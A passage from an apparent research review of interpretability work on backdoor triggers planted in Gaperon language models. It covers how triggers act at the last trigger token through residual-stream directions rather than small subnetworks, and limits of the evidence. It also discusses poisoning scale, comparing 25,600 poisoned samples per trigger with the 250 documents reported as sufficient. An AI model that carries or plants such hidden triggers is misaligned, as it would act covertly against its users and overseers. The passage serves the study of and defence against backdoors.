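A trigger can act at a narrow position in the prompt without being carried by a small subnetwork, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. The weights that process the last trigger token also process every other token in the prompt, so no mask on the weights could remove that position. The controlling features are directions in the residual stream, not sets of weights, so they don't define a small subnetwork either. None of the three papers identifies a small set of weights that is enough to carry the trigger, or one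 that can be removed to disable the trigger while leaving the rest of the model intact.

### One team, one family and one harmless behaviour

All three papers come from the same group at Inria, some of whose members also built Gaperon. The papers also depend on one another. Antoun and colleagues analysed the last trigger token because Kulumba and colleagues had found a bottleneck there, so a mistake in the earlier work could have carried over. Agreement between the papers is therefore weaker support than agreement between independent teams would be.

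Kulumba and colleagues traced only the French trigger in the 8B model, because their measurements for German were too noisy to interpret. The SAEs for the 24B model did not train reliably, so only the comparison of attention heads covers all three sizes. Antoun and colleagues also tried the Apertus models, whose developers had planted a trigger for German with just 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. In early tests, those models did not respond reliably to the trigger, so they could not be used for comparison.

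A trigger for French probably favours reuse of existing circuits, because Gaperon was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of French. A trigger for gibberish, which no ordinary text requires, might need output components of its own. A backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests probably lies in between. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need dedicated ones.

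Gaperon's training data also contained an unusually large amount of poison. Its 25,600 samples per trigger are about 100 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. This much repetition may have given the models a cleaner and more specialised trigger detector than a real attacker's few hundred documents would produce. Comparing the detectors in otherwise identical models trained on 250 and 25,600 samples would test this.
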